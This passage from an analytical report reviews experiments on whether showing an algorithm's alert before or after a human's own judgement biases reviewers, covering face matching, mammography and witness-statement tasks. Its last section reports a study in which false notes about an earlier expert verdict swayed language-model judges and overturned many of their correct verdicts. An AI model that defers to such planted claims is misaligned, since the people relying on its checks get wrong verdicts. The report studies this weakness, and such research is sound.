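| Estimated chance of stealing, "very likely" clips | 43.7% | 64.7% | 52.5% |
| Estimated chance of stealing, "very unlikely" clips | 37.4% | 26.7% | 36.3% |
| Correct predictions, "very likely" clips | 40.7% | 60.9% | 46.9% |
| Correct predictions, "very unlikely" clips | 62.7% | 66.6% | 62.6% |

A flag for stealing raised the estimate by 21 points when people saw it before making a judgement and by 9 points when they saw it afterwards. Accuracy improved significantly only with the early flags, and that improvement depended on the flags being mostly right. The published averages combine right and wrong flags, so they don't show how many wrong ones people would have caught.

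People who saw the flags early didn't seem to be saving effort. They spent 36.5 seconds on each clip, compared with 38.2 for those who saw the flags late, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups also had similar beliefs about the flags' accuracy. But when asked how they had judged flagged clips, 71 per cent of the early group described following the algorithm at least partly, compared with 35 per cent of the late group.

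Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also list 13 earlier studies of algorithmic advice. The advice affected decisions in the nine studies where people received it before forming a judgement, but not in the four where they received it afterwards. In one of those four, restaurant inspectors ranked the places they wanted to inspect and then largely ignored the algorithm's ranking. The 13 studies differ in much besides timing, so the experiment is better evidence. It may understate the effect of judging before seeing the advice, because the group that received the advice later only had to think about a guess, not write one down.

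### Witness statements and a wrong verdict

Agudo and colleagues required people to write down a judgement. In their first experiment, 150 people from Spain each read about three crimes. Each case had seven witness statements, which all pointed towards innocence or all towards guilt. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, agreeing with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicting them in the third.

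One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement of high, medium or low without the rating on the screen. The other group did the steps in reverse order. When the AI was wrong, 66.2 per cent of the people who judged before seeing its rating gave the answer the witnesses supported, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who had already seen it. When the AI was right, 35.1 per cent of the people who judged first got both cases right, compared with 63.2 per cent of those who had already seen its ratings.

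These figures compare people who had seen the AI's rating with people who hadn't yet seen it. Most of the protection from judging first disappeared once the rating was revealed. In the case the AI got wrong, only 43.2 per cent of the judgement-first group still gave the right answer after seeing its rating, compared with 34.2 per cent of the AI-first group when they confirmed or modified the rating. The difference wasn't significant. An agency that asks for a blind judgement should therefore at least keep it on record and examine the cases where the reviewer later changes it.

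Few people accepted the AI's wrong rating outright (15 of 76 in the AI-first group and 10 of 74 in the other group). By subtraction, about 45 per cent of each group chose "medium". In alert review, a wrong alert could leave a reviewer undecided about a case they would otherwise have clearly dismissed, and the default outcome would then apply.

In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers rated nine easier cases on a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence but the AI indicated guilt, people who saw the AI's rating before judging put the probability of guilt at 28.2 on average, compared with 18.1 for those who judged first. Both averages are well below 50, so the shift might change few verdicts in cases this clear, but it could change many in cases close to a reviewer's cut-off. When the AI was right, the order made no significant difference, perhaps because the evidence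 was clear enough without its help.

Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. People were most accurate when they gave an estimate, saw the algorithm's estimate and then gave another. Showing the algorithm's estimate after a person's first judgement can therefore help, even though doing so undid much of the benefit of judging first in Agudo and colleagues' first experiment.

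### Searching an X-ray before seeing the prompts

US regulators require radiologists to examine a mammogram unaided before they see prompts from detection software, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022). Kunar tested different ways of presenting these prompts to people without medical training. In the first experiment, cancers were rare and most prompts marked the wrong place, as in Kunar and Watson's third experiment.

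Sometimes the prompts appeared with the image. At other times, participants could search first and then choose whether to see the prompts, which they did in only 34 per cent of trials. A second experiment compared automatic prompts with prompts that always appeared after an unaided search. Searching first reduced the number of missed cancers overall without increasing false alarms.

The result on false alarms matters more for alert review and is less encouraging. Kunar had predicted that an unaided search would reduce both false alarms and misses when a prompt was wrong. The reported result is only that false alarms did not increase, and they would have to decrease for there to be fewer wrongful confirmations.

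People may also take less care over an unaided first look. Kunar describes eye-tracking research by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people who expected prompts to follow looked at less of the image than people who would get none. Reviewers who know that the alert will appear on the next screen might also skim the file. An agency could discourage this by assessing reviewers on their first answers as well as their final ones.

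### Labels reading "same" and "different"

In the studies of face matching, people saw the verdict and the faces together. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) modelled its task on the work of officers who supervise electronic passport gates. Students compared 210 pairs of photos, each labelled "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, 60 per cent of the labels were right, 20 per cent wrong and 20 per cent "unresolved". The researchers told 30 students to ignore the labels and another 30 to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong. The table shows how often they judged the pairs correctly.

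| Pair and label | Told to ignore labels | Told to check carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Different people, labelled "different" | 69% | 70% |
| Different people, labelled "unresolved" | 63% | 69% |
| Different people, labelled "same" | 61% | 48% |
| Same person, labelled "same" | 81% | 85% |
| Same person, labelled "unresolved" | 76% | 74% |
| Same person, labelled "different" | 72% | 66% |

A pair of different people labelled "same" is equivalent to a wrong alert. Students who had to check the labels caught 48 per cent of these pairs, fewer than students who had to ignore the labels. This is only weak evidence against telling reviewers to verify alerts, because the two groups' accuracy on wrongly labelled pairs didn't differ significantly and each student saw only three pairs of different people labelled "same".

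In a third experiment, 30 students saw no wrong labels in the first two-thirds of the task, and for the first third they also learned after each answer whether they were right. When wrong labels then appeared, students' accuracy on pairs of different people was 39 percentage points lower with a wrong label than with a right one. This figure is rough because it includes only one wrongly labelled pair of different people per student. Across all wrongly labelled pairs, however, these students did significantly worse than those who had to ignore the labels. Evidently, a long run of correct labels can leave people less able to judge correctly when a label is wrong.

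*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) examined whether labels affect the criterion or sensitivity. It analysed the answers of 343 volunteers who judged 12 pairs of faces. Some saw no labels. Among the rest, half saw a given pair labelled "same person" and half saw it labelled "different people", so the labels gave no useful information.

| Label | True matches accepted | Different people accepted as a match | d′ | c |
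|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The criterion clearly differed between the two labels. Fysh and Bindemann had suggested that labels draw attention away from the faces, which should reduce sensitivity, but Howard and colleagues found no clear reduction. They based this on overlapping confidence intervals, which don't rule out a small loss, and d′ was slightly lower with the label "same person".

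The word "same" makes people accept weaker resemblance. This change of criterion is enough to explain why accuracy rises with correct labels and falls with wrong ones. If seeing "same person" instead of no label had the same effect on the 5,750 alerts in the worked example, it would add about 297 wrongful confirmations and prevent 16 wrongful dismissals. This projection is uncertain because the clear difference was between the two labels, not between either label and no label.

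Half of those who saw labels believed they came from a computer, and the rest believed they came from a person. The labels had almost the same effect on both groups, although more people distrusted other humans' ability to identify faces (18 per cent) than computers' (8 per cent). Presenting an alert as a colleague's opinion is therefore unlikely to make reviewers more independent.

Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that the algorithm's decisions influence people more when masks make faces harder to judge. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports a similar effect when people are hurried. Asking for a judgement before showing the alert may therefore be most useful for difficult files in busy offices, although finding time for it is also hardest there.

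### The cost of judging blind

Holding back the alert means giving up its help when it is right. Suppose that showing the alert first makes reviewers uphold an additional share r of the correct alerts and the same share of the wrong ones. If p is the share of alerts that are correct, the change in overall accuracy is

$$rp-r(1-p)=r(2p-1)$$

When p is 75 per cent, as for the *Golden Balls* flags, and r is 10 per cent, accuracy rises by 5 points. In the worked example, where only 13.9 per cent of alerts are correct, accuracy falls by 7.2 points with the same r, because there are 80 fewer wrongful dismissals but 495 more wrongful confirmations. Showing the alert before asking for a judgement would then be worthwhile only if a wrongful dismissal did far more harm than a wrongful confirmation, or if reviewers followed correct alerts more readily than wrong ones.

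The experiments provide less evidence about how much time a blind first look adds. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant difference in viewing time, but their participants had to spend at least 20 seconds on each clip. A bank reviewer may have thousands of transactions to search, and the alert shows which ones to open. If a blind first look added two minutes to each of the 5,750 files, it would take about 192 extra hours. A compromise would be to show the flagged transactions without the score or the words "high risk". This would save time but still direct the reviewer to the evidence the algorithm had used.

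Another option is to hide the software's verdict from the reviewer and combine the two judgements by a fixed rule. Knoche and Rigoll (2023), in *Tackling Face Verification Edge Cases*, had 60 people judge difficult face pairs this way. Their rule used the person's answer only when the software was unsure and the person was sufficiently confident. They tested it with three face-recognition models on four sets of photos. In 10 of the 12 combinations, accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point or not at all. The largest gain, 2.35 points, came where the software was least accurate. The method keeps the person's judgement independent, but these gains are small for the amount of human work involved.

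### When the reviewer knows that every case was flagged

If a queue contains only flagged cases, reviewers know the software flagged each one before they open the file, even if its score is hidden. Because this knowledge is the same for every file, it can't help them tell guilty people from innocent ones, but it can change how much evidence they require to judge someone guilty and lead them to search for guilt. Scores and reasons for flagging vary between files, so hiding them still removes some of the software's influence.

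An agency could mix unflagged cases into the queue without telling reviewers which are which. In the worked example, adding one random unflagged person for every alert would double the workload and reduce the share of guilty people from 13.9 to about 7.1 per cent. Making guilty people rarer could cause reviewers to miss more of them. Kunar describes a laboratory search task in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the displays contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. Adding fewer unflagged cases would limit this problem, but reviewers could then correctly assume that almost every file had been flagged.

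Random unflagged cases might also be easy to recognise. A passenger who booked an ordinary return flight months ahead and paid by card doesn't look like someone the software would flag. Cases just below the threshold would be more convincing, but officials would have to examine the private records of people the software had not flagged. Old cases with known outcomes would avoid most of this intrusion and let the agency measure each reviewer's errors.

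The experiments on order and labels don't test mixed queues. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy included 16 unflagged clips among the 20, but participants could see which were flagged, and the proportion never varied. Participants in the groups with flags also rated contestants in unflagged clips as about 3 points more likely to steal than the control group did, so the flags may have made them more suspicious of unflagged contestants too. Before relying on mixed queues, an agency could randomly assign reviewers to mixed or alert-only queues and compare their errors on the same cases, using ones where the correct answer is known.

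### AI systems as judges

A prior verdict can also sway AI systems that act as judges. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four language models that checked whether another AI system had completed a task, using tools such as running code and inspecting files. Adding a false note that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict overturned up to 40 per cent of a model's correct verdicts. In four of the five sets of tasks (all except software repairs), notes claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming success. In one model, an instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts cut the share of correct verdicts overturned from 18 to 5 per cent, but it also cut the share of mistakes corrected from 30 to 12 per cent. The greater effect of notes claiming failure contrasts with the lie-detection experiments, in which people resisted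 a machine's accusations, so an agency shouldn't assume that a wording tested on AI judges will affect human reviewers in the same way.
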